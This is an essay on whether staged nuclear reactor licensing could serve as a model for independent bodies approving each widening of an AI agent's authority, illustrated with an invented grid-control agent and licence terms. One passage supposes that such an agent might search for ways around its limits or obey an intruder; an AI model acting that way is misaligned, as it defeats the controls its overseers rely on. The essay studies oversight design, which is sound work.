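# Staged nuclear reactor licensing as a model for independent approval of AI autonomy

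## How reactors are licensed in stages, and the argument for doing the same with AI

Most countries with nuclear power license reactors in stages. The regulator first decides whether a company may build the plant, and later whether the company may load fuel and operate it. Some regulators also require approval for the first start and each increase in power. Each decision is based on its own evidence. For instance, an application to operate must describe the final design and operating procedures, which are seldom complete when the company applies to build.

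In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a plant only if it has what the law calls "reasonable assurance" that the public will be safe. It requires less assurance to approve construction than to approve operation.

The idea of licensing AI in stages concerns systems that take actions rather than only answer questions. A body independent of both the developer and the user would have to approve each expansion of what such a system may do on its own, and would ask for new evidence each time. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how reactor licensing works in detail and why reactors need it.

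A reactor is dangerous because splitting uranium atoms for heat leaves behind intensely radioactive fragments. If they escape, people breathe them in, eat them in food or have to abandon their land. They can escape through a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl in 1986, where a power surge during a test destroyed the reactor, or through a loss of cooling. Cooling matters even after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments keep producing heat. A reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts still gives off roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 a day later, and without cooling the fuel melts. This happened in 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, in three reactors that had shut down as designed. Fresh fuel is only mildly radioactive, and the dangerous material builds up as the reactor runs. The hazard therefore rises through the same stages at which regulators decide whether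 a project may proceed, from none at a building site, to a little in a newly loaded core, to a great deal in a core that has run for months at full power.

### One reactor, from application to full power

A utility that wants to build one large reactor in the United States can use the older licensing route, called Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations. According to Lutz and White's *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (2024), 92 of the 94 commercial power reactors then running in the country were licensed this way.

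The utility first needs a construction permit, which lets it build the reactor but not operate it. Talks with the NRC's staff usually start well before the formal application, and about six months ahead, the staff may read the utility's drafts and point out gaps. The application contains an environmental report, evidence that the utility can pay, and a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the proposed design, the site and how the plant would respond to various hypothetical accidents. The staff check all this against the regulations, send written questions where they are not satisfied, and can audit files that the utility did not submit. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the review also covers the applicant's technical qualifications to run a plant.

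The staff then publish a safety evaluation. A separate panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the utility's and the staff's work and reports to the commissioners. The law also requires a hearing before any construction permit is issued. In July 2024 the commissioners voted to hold these hearings in writing, which Lutz and White expect will shorten them from about four months to eight weeks. Finally, the commissioners vote based on the preliminary safety report, the staff's evaluation of it, the environmental review and the hearing record.

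The NRC may let a utility prepare the site before it has a permit, provided that the work has nothing to do with nuclear safety and that the utility restores the site if the NRC refuses the permit. The restoration requirement is small, but it shows the agency trying to remain free to refuse.

The utility needs no new permission during construction, but NRC inspectors check the work against the permit and the design documents behind it. Meanwhile, the utility applies for an operating license, which would allow it to load fuel and run the reactor. It submits a final safety analysis report with the finished design and the procedures for normal operation and emergencies. The staff write a second evaluation, and the advisory committee gives its own view. The NRC holds a hearing only if someone whose interests the license might affect asks for one. The commissioners again make the decision.

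Once it has the license, the utility decides when to load fuel, based on its own tests of pumps, valves and controls and subject to any conditions the NRC has attached. A combined license, available since 1989, joins permission to build with conditional permission to operate. A utility with this kind of license cannot load fuel until the commissioners verify that it has completed a list of inspections, tests and analyses and met the acceptance criteria written into the license years earlier.

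To start the first chain reaction, operators slowly remove neutron-absorbing material from the core until the reaction sustains itself at close to zero power, and physicists compare their measurements with the designers' predictions. In the next stage, power ascension, operators raise the reactor to full power over weeks or months, pausing at set levels for tests. Some tests are deliberately harsh, such as cutting the plant off from the grid to see whether it settles safely. In the United States, the utility's managers decide whether to move to the next level, based on the test program in the final safety report and the results so far, while NRC inspectors watch. Regulators elsewhere may make some of these decisions themselves, as the French regulator did at Flamanville 3 in Normandy. A hold point is a stage that nobody may pass until a named party has agreed, based on stated evidence. The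 last hold point is full power, the level of which is set in the operating license. The utility then runs the plant within the license, usually for an initial term of 40 years, and the NRC continues to inspect it.

A company can also settle some questions before it starts a project. The NRC can approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor for it, and the approval lasts 10 to 20 years. It can also certify a standard design for 15 years without reference to a site. Later applicants who use the approved site or design do not have to argue those points again. Certification makes a design hard to change. Even the NRC can change it only if the design broke the rules in force when it was certified or if adequate protection of the public requires it. The NRC notes that the evidence comes mainly from the applicant. The agency is independent in that it judges this material itself and can ask for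 more.

Much of this is now changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC, with tight deadlines for licensing decisions. In July 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets commercial applicants rely on approvals that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already given to demonstration reactors of the same design. In November the agency announced that the advisory committee would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). The order of the stages has not changed, but fewer people are checking each one, at least for familiar designs, so anyone who proposes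 to copy American reactor licensing has to specify which version.

### Handing authority to an AI agent

The counterpart of a licensing stage is a handover step: a defined widening of what an AI system may decide or do without a person's agreement. Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity grid buys an AI agent for its control room, and brings it into use like this:

- **Step 1.** The agent advises. It forecasts demand and recommends which power stations to turn up or which lines to switch, and the human controllers do the switching.
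- **Step 2.** The agent acts after a person approves each action. It prepares a command, a controller confirms it, and the agent sends it.
- **Step 3.** The agent acts alone within limits of size and reversibility. It might move up to 50 megawatts from one power station to another, or open a line that it can close again within minutes. It still needs a controller for anything bigger, and for anything that would cut customers off.
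- **Step 4.** The agent runs the grid, and people can only stop it.

The example, including the figure of 50 megawatts, is invented. It is useful because each step specifies particular powers in a particular place. A general grade of independence, or autonomy level, does not do this, because an agent that sorts email and one that switches power lines could have the same grade.

Step 2 is more than a formality, even though a person still approves every command. It is the first time the agent has a live connection to the switches, and a controller who confirms several hundred commands in a shift may well stop reading them. The hazard grows from step to step, as it does in a reactor, but here it grows because a mistake can have wider effects, not because anything accumulates inside the agent. At step 1 a bad recommendation does harm only if a controller follows it, while at step 4 a bad decision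 could black out a city before anyone notices.

Today, the grid company and the developer would largely decide between themselves how much to let the agent do, though the company would have to follow reliability rules whatever software it used. In other fields, products such as medical devices and driverless cars often need a public regulator's approval first.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written more than most companies about how it expects to widen its models' authority. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, describes the present limits as one stage in a relationship in which "autonomy will be extended" as research and infrastructure make trust possible. It also says the company will "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". Both passages were still in the version on Anthropic's website in late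 May. Its main writers, Askell and Carlsmith, argue much as a nuclear regulator might that people need ways to tell how far to trust an AI's judgment, by type of situation and by level of risk, and that experience has to build up before trust does.

The difference is who decides. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from the businesses that build products on it and from the people who use those products. When they disagree about safety, Anthropic gives the final say to its own official decision-making, though it accepts that government regulation can bind the company. The passages on autonomy don't list steps, set a test for moving from one to the next, or give an outside body a vote, although Anthropic hopes to make its conduct easier for outsiders to trust. Its separate policy on catastrophic risks is more structured, but Anthropic (2023) calls it "a voluntary framework", and the company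 can rewrite it at will. Three versions took effect between late April and early July 2026.

Customers also press developers to loosen these limits. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits were terms in a contract, since Anthropic's constitution does not govern military deployments. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Whether a machine may use lethal force without a person's agreement is the most serious form of the autonomy question, yet it was left to a commercial negotiation and then a lawsuit, with no third party responsible for asking what evidence would justify the step.

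### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have little to do with licensing power plants. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She sorted them into four groups: the early years of the atomic age, international security, international institutions and treaties, and safety regulation within a country. Only the last group bears directly on staged approval, and it is relatively new. The works in this group also draw on aviation, medicines and finance. They recommend setting risk thresholds in advance, requiring developers to show that they stay below them, creating a single oversight body with technical expertise, establishing liability rules, and reporting accidents and near misses. Some also recommend monitoring throughout development,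 testing and deployment, which is close to staging, but none of the lessons Hatz reports calls for separate permission each time an AI system is given more authority.

The familiar objections in this literature are that AI is software, which is harder to watch than uranium, that it has uses throughout the economy, changes fast and is led by private companies, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful despite these objections. It provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and deterrence, as well as warnings from schemes that failed, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. It also makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. She finds the work on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks.

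That optimism calls for some caution. The review included only works that drew on the nuclear field and made recommendations for AI, so it was less likely to count people who had looked at the comparison and found nothing useful in it. More important, the three uses of the analogy that Hatz defends still work when the two fields differ greatly. She accepts that copying a policy directly requires close similarity, and licensing AI authority in stages would mean copying a policy. The proposal therefore depends on the two fields being alike in the respects that make staged licensing work.

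### The argument in eight premises

Those respects can be set out as eight premises for the conclusion that an approving body, independent of developer and user, could decide on each handover step much as a nuclear regulator decides on each stage of a reactor's life, and that such a body would be worth having. The full conclusion needs all eight premises, but a weaker one might hold without some of them. For example, if good conduct at step 3 turned out to reveal little about step 4, the body could still approve the grid agent's first three steps and refuse the fourth.

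1. **The approving body can specify what it is approving.** An operating license covers a described plant at a named site, run by a named company. For the grid agent there would have to be an equally definite answer, whether that is a version of the software, the software with its tools and limits, or the grid company's whole way of using it.

2. **Early permission does not force later permission.** A utility with a finished reactor can still fail to get an operating license. In the same way, a grid company that has rebuilt its control room around step 2 would have to face a real chance of hearing no to step 3.

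3. **Authority divides into separate steps.** Between advising on the grid and running it there must be stopping places that hold in practice, so that an agent with permission for small, reversible actions cannot add them up into a large, irreversible one.

4. **Performance at one step is evidence about the next.** Engineers raise a reactor's power in stages because its behavior at a quarter of full power helps them predict its behavior at half. The premise is that a year of good conduct under supervision likewise helps to predict what the agent will do without it.

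5. **Approval can keep up with change.** The NRC certifies a reactor design for 15 years. Developers replace AI models every few months, and an approval has to remain valid through the replacements, or the body has to renew it quickly enough to matter.

6. **The approver is independent and able.** It must not depend on the developer or the customer for its money or its conclusions. It must also understand the system well enough to find the faults that the developer has missed or would prefer not to mention.

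7. **Someone can withdraw the authority.** The NRC can order a plant to shut down. For the grid agent, withdrawal means that people can take back the work at short notice and still know how to do it.

8. **The gain exceeds the cost of delay.** Every month of review is a month in which the grid goes without whatever the agent would have done better than its controllers. The accidents that the review prevents have to be worth more than that.

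## What is being approved: a machine, an operator, a company or a grant of authority

A US operating license authorizes one company to run one plant at one site, up to a maximum power and until a set end date, and the company cannot transfer it without the NRC's consent. A utility that wants another two percent of power has to apply for an amendment, even if the equipment can already deliver it. If it builds an identical reactor next door, it needs a second license. According to *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, the whole system assumes that reactors are large, built on site and essentially one-off.

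The NRC can specify what it is approving fairly easily, since a reactor stays in one place and one company runs it. A reactor license covers the machine, the company and the use together, while the NRC licenses the people at the controls individually. A license for the grid agent could cover the software, the agent as the holder of a job, the company that uses it, or a particular set of powers.

### The people at the controls

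A would-be reactor operator has to pass a written examination and an operating test. Under the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, the utility may write the examination for the agency to approve, or ask the agency to write it.

The conditions of an operator's license are in Part 55 of the federal regulations, under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR. The license covers only the controls it lists, at one facility. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the job. To stay in practice, operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before taking the controls again.

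Operators requalify continuously, completing a training program of up to two years and then starting another. Each program includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Operators practice responding to losses of coolant, power failures and control rods that will not move, mostly on a simulator that must closely match their own plant. They must also keep up with changes to the plant's design, procedures and license. When an operator's license comes up for renewal, the NRC reviews the operator's record, including any notices of violations.

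### Machine or operator

If the approving body treated the grid agent as a machine, the applicant would describe its design, list the ways it could fail and show that the grid could cope with each. This works for most of the automatic equipment in a reactor. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 gives the example of a protection system that acts when a measurement crosses a set limit, which an engineer can look up. In what the plan calls an autonomous system, training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. The applicant could identify the exact file that contains such an agent's model and still be unable to predict what the agent would do in an untested situation.

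The other option is to treat the agent as an operator and examine it. Examiners test a candidate reactor operator by watching what the person does in a sample of situations, so licensing doesn't require a theory of the human brain. Much of Part 55 would carry over directly. The agent's license would cover one facility and a list of controls, expire on a set date, and require regular re-examination and tests on a simulator of the actual grid.

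However, examiners can rely on a sample of tasks partly because they know that a person who handles a coolant leak well and can explain why will probably handle a slightly different leak. There is less reason to assume this of an AI model, which may beat every human operator on one problem and fail on a similar one. The rule about staying in practice would also have to change. Software doesn't lose skill without practice, but a developer can replace it overnight, so the approving body would need proof that the agent in use is the one that passed. An operator who breaks the rules can lose a livelihood, but an agent has nothing comparable to lose, so the penalties would have to fall on a company.

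The approval body would probably need both a description like those used for machines, to identify the agent, and tests like those given to operators, to find out how it behaves. Neither would limit the damage if the tests were misleading. The NRC's recent rules for small reactors are more helpful for limiting that damage than its rules for operators.

### Reactors that need fewer people

The strategic plan sets out five levels of AI and autonomy for nuclear plants. At level 0 there is no AI. At level 1, AI helps with work that cannot affect the plant's safety or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At level 3, AI decides and acts under human oversight, and at level 4 it does so without relying on people.

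The agency calls these levels "notional" and says only that higher ones may need more scrutiny. Even so, *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) considered the plan the most significant guidance on AI governance that the nuclear industry had, and found that regulators had taken few concrete measures. Much of the existing guidance is written as if a person does the work. An analysis reported by Nuclear Engineering International found possible gaps concerning AI in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides, some because the wording implies manual action.

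The NRC has gone further in a rule that does not depend on AI. Part 53, a new licensing route in effect since April 2026, has a category for plants that can handle an accident without human help. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, these plants must meet their safety limits without relying on anything an operator does. Their safety features must also keep working if operators make credible mistakes, whether they fail to act or do the wrong thing.

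Operators at these plants do not need individual licenses. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone whose job may involve working the controls is automatically licensed, although the NRC can suspend that person's license. The NRC can relax its control over operators because it has already established that they cannot cause a serious accident.

The same reasoning could apply to step 3, where the grid agent acts alone within limits. If equipment outside the agent keeps the harm from its worst possible command tolerable, the approving body needs to know much less about the agent's judgment. But the test would have to be stricter than the NRC's, which concerns human error. An AI agent might search for a way around a limit or follow an intruder's instructions, so the engineers should assume the agent is trying to get past the equipment.

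The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, published in May 2026, sets out a further proposal, Part 57, that deals directly with reactors that run themselves. According to the agency's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include design features and programs for running a reactor from another site or autonomously. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

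Reactors have to qualify first. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that generally favors nuclear power, explains the two main criteria in its analysis *Part 57*. In a worst-case accident, nobody outside the site may receive more than 1 rem, roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. The reactor may also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, perhaps a tenth of what a large one holds. The group supports the general approach but notes that remote and autonomous operation changes how people detect and correct faults. It wants the NRC to explain what would replace resident inspectors, and how a company would show that operators remain unimportant to safety throughout the plant's life.

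This was still a proposal when the NRC last reported on it. President Trump's 2025 order required a final rule by November 23, 2026. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order. No report of a final Part 57 had appeared by early December. There is also little experience to draw on. When the draft came out in the spring, no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere in the world, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era Of Reactors*.

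### Certifying a level of autonomy

The closest existing proposal for AI comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as separate from the agent's capability and from the tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator might run all day unwatched, while a very capable one might consult its user before every action. Their five levels describe the user's role:

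1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps. If it suggests an action, it waits for approval.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to do something consequential.
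5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

They then propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which a given agent may operate. A third party, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would issue it. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent, along with an autonomy case, which is an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. The certificate would apply to one technical specification, including the model, prompts and tools, and to one operating environment. A change to either could invalidate it.

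This is a good answer to the question of which agent the body has approved. It is a weaker answer to the question of what the agent may do, as the grid example shows:

| Grid agent | NRC level | Feng and colleagues' level |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: advises | 2 | 1 |
| Step 2: acts after approval | Between 2 and 3, since the agent sends the command itself | 1 or 4, depending on who does the planning |
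| Step 3: acts alone within limits | 3 | 4 |
| Step 4: runs the grid, and people can only stop it | 3 or 4, depending on whether anyone is watching | 5 |

The placements are approximate, but they show that a level 4 certificate could cover an agent that needs approval for every command, one that can move 50 megawatts without approval, and one with a limit of 5,000 megawatts.

Feng and colleagues say that an autonomy case does not show that the level is safe. They suggest including it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An agent's level can also be a poor guide to its risk. In their example, a level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after one easy click of approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that does the same thing alone.

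The paper's sketch of how to measure an agent's autonomy level also has a problem. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then increase the help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. An agent that is bad at the work could therefore get a low level even if, left alone, it would do the work badly without asking anyone. A grid company needs to know whether the agent stops when it should, which a success rate does not measure.

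### Approving a model, a company or a use

Most proposals to license AI focus on whether a developer may train or release a model. This leaves the steps of handing control to the model almost unaddressed, because the same model could advise operators in one control room and run the grid in another. A body that decides only on release must either assume the riskiest use or ignore it.

The model is also hard to define. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, which got better results largely by spending longer on each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below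 the bill's threshold. The paper adds that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power it uses as it runs. A license for the grid agent would therefore have to specify the agent's tools and even how long the model may spend on each answer, as well as the model's name.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the large companies that build the most advanced systems. The rules might apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a threshold, and cover its procedures as well as its models. This approach makes sense for the dangers that concern Ball and Ramakrishnan, some of which arise inside a developer before it releases anything. It would do little about the grid agent, because the grid operator decides how much the agent may do and presumably spends little on AI research.

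That leaves approval of each use, which they criticize because the paperwork can discourage people from adopting AI. This is a fair objection, and it would apply to the handover steps. If two hundred grid companies wanted the same agent, the approving body could face two hundred applications. Part 57 offers a partial solution. It would let one application cover many reactors of a standard design at different sites, and questions settled once would stay settled for later applicants. Each reactor would still need a license. Similarly, an AI developer could have its control-room agent examined once, and each grid company would then need to make a case only for its own network, limits and staff.

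### A license for step 3

A license for step 3 might look like this. The figures are again invented, and a real licensing body would get them from studies of the particular grid.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Holder | The grid company, by name. It answers for what the agent does and may not transfer the license. |
| Agent | One version of the model, with its instructions, tools and limit on thinking time. |
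| Domain | The company's network in one region, in normal conditions. In an emergency, controllers take over. |
| Permitted actions | Moving output between listed power stations, and opening or closing listed lines. |
| Size | 50 megawatts per action and 150 megawatts in any hour. No action may cut customers off. |
| Reversibility | Only actions that a controller could undo within ten minutes without the agent's help. |
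| Speed | One command every two minutes at most. |
| Copies | One copy connected to the switches. A spare may run but may not send commands. |
| Human veto | Controllers see each command 30 seconds before it takes effect and can cancel it. They can also disconnect the agent with a switch that it cannot operate. |
| Term | One year. |

The limits only work in combination. An agent restricted to 50 megawatts per action could still move 1,500 megawatts in an hour by issuing a command every two minutes, so there is also an hourly total. Reversibility is the hardest limit to write down because it depends on the state of the grid. A line that a controller could safely close again at 3 a.m. might be impossible to close at 6 p.m. after a fault elsewhere. Something other than the agent would have to check reversibility before each command.

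The grid company could put a separate program between the agent and the switches to block any command outside the limits. This program would follow fixed rules, so engineers could test it as they test other automatic equipment. The approving body could then treat the program as the machine and the agent as the operator. It would still have to examine the agent, because a bad command can be within the limits.

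Companies can already write many of these terms into their own policies. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from an assistant that only recommends to an agent with wide freedom under set policies. Those policies can cover permitted actions, approval thresholds and what happens when something fails. The paper illustrates the framework with an agent that answers customers' emails, but not with results from a real deployment. The framework is for a company governing its own agents, so the company that wants the work done also decides when to loosen the limits.

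One term is beyond any single license holder's control. If twenty grid companies each had a license for the same agent, a shared fault could make all twenty copies move power the wrong way in the same hour, up to 3,000 megawatts in total. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail at once for the same reason. The approving body would have to add up the authority it had granted to each model across all its licenses, and refuse some applications that looked harmless on their own.

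The first premise seems to hold for step 3. The body can specify what it is approving, mostly in quantities it can check without understanding the model. This depends on the agent acting through a small number of switches. The example agent that Feng and colleagues use to explain their levels has a web browser and can run code on an ordinary computer. Its permitted actions would include almost anything a person can do online, there is no equivalent of megawatts to limit their size, and it cannot take back a sent email. A license could restrict the agent to certain websites or cap its spending, but a list of permitted actions short enough to check might exclude most of what people want such an agent for.

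## Permission to build and permission to operate as separate decisions

A carefully worded license for step 3 is of little use if the approving body cannot realistically refuse it. By the time the grid company applies, it may have spent heavily and budgeted on the assumption of approval. Nuclear regulators face the same problem with far larger sums. A utility applies for its operating license after spending most of the money, and an idle reactor earns nothing. Critics of two-step licensing argued from the start that no agency would refuse a license at that point. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), which concerned a reactor near Detroit.

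### The Detroit case

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of 14 utilities and 7 equipment manufacturers, applied to build a breeder reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses, as fast neutrons from its core turn some of the surrounding uranium into plutonium fuel. About two million people lived within 30 miles of the site.

In August 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a provisional construction permit without a hearing, as the law then allowed. It did so even though a report from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The permit required the company to submit a final report before operating the reactor, showing that the finished design gave reasonable assurance of public safety.

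Three labor unions objected within the month. They argued that the reactor was inherently unsafe with the technology of the day, and that once the company had spent $45 million, the commission would license it without proper regard for the public. The commission held hearings for seven months in 1957 and upheld the permit in December 1958.

In its final decision, in May 1959, the commission upheld the permit again but qualified its main finding. It had earlier found reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. It now found this only "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", and explained that it would want more assurance before operation. The commission also admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactivity. It expected research,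 and experience at other fast reactors, to settle the matter before the company finished building.

The unions went to court, and in June 1960 the D.C. Circuit ruled for them by two votes to one in *International Union v. United States*. Judge Edgerton held that the commission needed the same finding of safety before construction as before operation, partly because of the money involved. The company put the cost at $44 million, and the commission expected an overrun. Edgerton wrote that if someone spent such sums without knowing that the reactor was safe, the pressure to let it run "will be great and may be irresistible". The court also relied on this reasoning to let the unions sue. A permit that allowed only construction could harm them because, in the court's view, the company would very probably go on to get a license.

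Judge Burger, who later became Chief Justice, dissented. He could not believe that commissioners under oath would endanger the public to save 40 or 50 million dollars' worth of brick and steel, and he thought the investors knew they were gambling. He conceded that a large investment might subtly influence a licensing decision in a mature industry such as broadcasting. That influence would probably also exist in an industry with much larger investments.

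The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that the safety finding for a construction permit could be weaker than the one for an operating license. For a construction permit, the commission's regulation required only enough information to give reasonable assurance about a facility "of the general type proposed", whereas an operating license concerned the final design. Brennan thought this sensible because reactors were changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem during construction. He also pointed out that industry witnesses had complained to Congress in 1954 that the commission could let a company build a reactor and then refuse to let it operate. Congress left that part of the bill unchanged, so it presumably meant to allow such a refusal.

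The company and the government both conceded that the law barred the commission from considering the money spent on construction when it decided whether to license operation, and the majority would not assume that the commission would break the law. The company was building at its own risk and might never get an operating license. If it did, the unions could challenge the license in court, and the commission would still have to approve each increase in power after a public hearing.

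Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought that Congress had required the full safety finding before construction. Senator Humphrey had proposed an amendment to make this explicit, and withdrew it only when the bill's manager assured him that a construction permit and a license were equivalent. Douglas also thought the majority naive about how agencies behave. He wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", because people want to salvage the investment and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive, useless plant.

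The majority described what the commission could lawfully consider, while Douglas predicted what would influence it. A rule against weighing the money spent on a plant does not refute his prediction, because a commissioner could sincerely follow the rule and still read doubtful evidence more generously once the plant was finished. Whether that happens depends on how regulators have behaved since.

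### What happened to finished plants

The company completed its reactor, Fermi 1, and the commission licensed it in 1963, at first for very low power. On October 5, 1966, as operators were raising the power, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium that cooled part of the core, and fuel in two assemblies melted. Engineers had added the plate late in the project as a precaution against a meltdown. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous release reached the surrounding area. The company restarted the reactor in 1970 and decided in 1972 to close it permanently.

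The appeals court had therefore been right that a license would follow. But the accident is weak evidence for Douglas's position. The strict early finding he wanted would have been based on an early design that did not include the plate, so reviewers could hardly have caught the fault at that stage. The later reviewers had the final design and missed the fault too.

Later plants are a better test because their owners had far more to lose. Cincinnati Gas & Electric and its partners began the Zimmer plant in Ohio in 1972, expecting it to cost about $240 million. In November 1982, when the plant was about 97 percent complete, the NRC stopped all safety-related construction because the company could not show that welds and other work met the required standard. By January 1984 the owners had spent around $1.7 billion, and finishing the plant and proving its quality might have cost as much again.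 They gave up that month and later converted the plant to burn coal.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island was an even larger loss. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, expected in the 1960s to spend less than $100 million but spent between $5 billion and $6 billion. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that people could not evacuate the area in time after an accident, and the county and the state refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC's rules made it very difficult to license a plant without their cooperation. In 1987 the agency changed the rules to let it accept a utility's own emergency plan, and in April 1989 it approved a full-power license. By then the company had agreed to hand the plant to New York State for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates. Shoreham never ran above 5 percent of full power, and the state had it dismantled.

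The NRC probably came closest to an outright refusal at Byron, in Illinois. In January 1984 one of its licensing boards denied the nearly finished plant an operating license because the board lacked confidence in the quality of the contractors' work. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the first of Byron's two reactors received a license to load fuel before the end of the year.

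It seems that neither the NRC nor its predecessor ever issued a final denial of an operating license for a finished commercial reactor. This record understates their power, because a demand for proof can be as effective as a refusal if the proof costs a billion dollars, as Zimmer's owners found. But Shoreham looks much like what Douglas predicted. With a finished plant waiting, the regulator relaxed the rule that was blocking its license, and the plant closed only because an elected government was willing to take it over.

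A clearer refusal came in Germany, where a consortium finished a breeder reactor at Kalkar in 1985 at a cost of about 7 billion marks. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia had granted a long series of partial construction permits but withheld the permit to load fuel, and the owners abandoned the project in 1991. Here too, the people who refused were politicians who had turned against the plant. An AI approval body made up only of technical reviewers might find it hard to refuse an applicant that had already spent the money.

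### Writing the tests into the license

The combined license is one way to relieve the pressure, because the regulator makes the main decision before anyone has spent much. The NRC created it in 1989 to make licensing more efficient and predictable, after utilities had seen plants like Shoreham stand idle for years.

Before it builds anything, the company submits essentially the same information that it would need for an operating license. It also specifies the tests and acceptance criteria it must meet before loading fuel, for example that a certain emergency pump delivers at least a stated flow of water. At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC publishes a notice, and opponents can ask for a hearing. They have to show that the company has not met the criteria or will not meet them, and they cannot use this hearing to reopen the whole case for the plant.

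The result is close to what the appeals court wanted in 1960, because regulators settle most safety questions before construction begins. It also suits investors, because a company that builds what it described and passes the listed tests can be fairly confident of being allowed to operate its plant.

Only two reactors have been through the whole process, Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC licensed both in 2012 and cleared Unit 3 to load fuel in August 2022, after it had met nearly 400 criteria. The system's weakness is that the design has to be almost complete at the start and is slow to change afterward. Vogtle's owners needed more than a hundred license amendments during construction.

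For this reason, some companies with new designs have returned to two-step licensing. In March 2024, TerraPower applied for a construction permit for a Wyoming reactor that, like Fermi 1, would be cooled by liquid sodium. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied in May 2025 to build a small reactor of a new type at Clinch River. Both can start building while engineers finish the design, but they accept the same risk the Detroit company took.

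An AI developer about to train a model knows less about the result than TerraPower knows about its reactor. The developer can specify the computing power and the training data but can only estimate what the model will be able to do, so a full combined license for a new model is impractical. A combined license might work better for the grid company. Before rebuilding the control room, the company could agree with the approving body on which results from step 2 would qualify it for step 3.

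### Licenses to train and licenses to release

Proposals to divide permission for AI in a similar way go back at least to 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered requiring a government license to release a highly capable model widely, and possibly another to develop it. The 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest systems and might be too burdensome for the models of the time.

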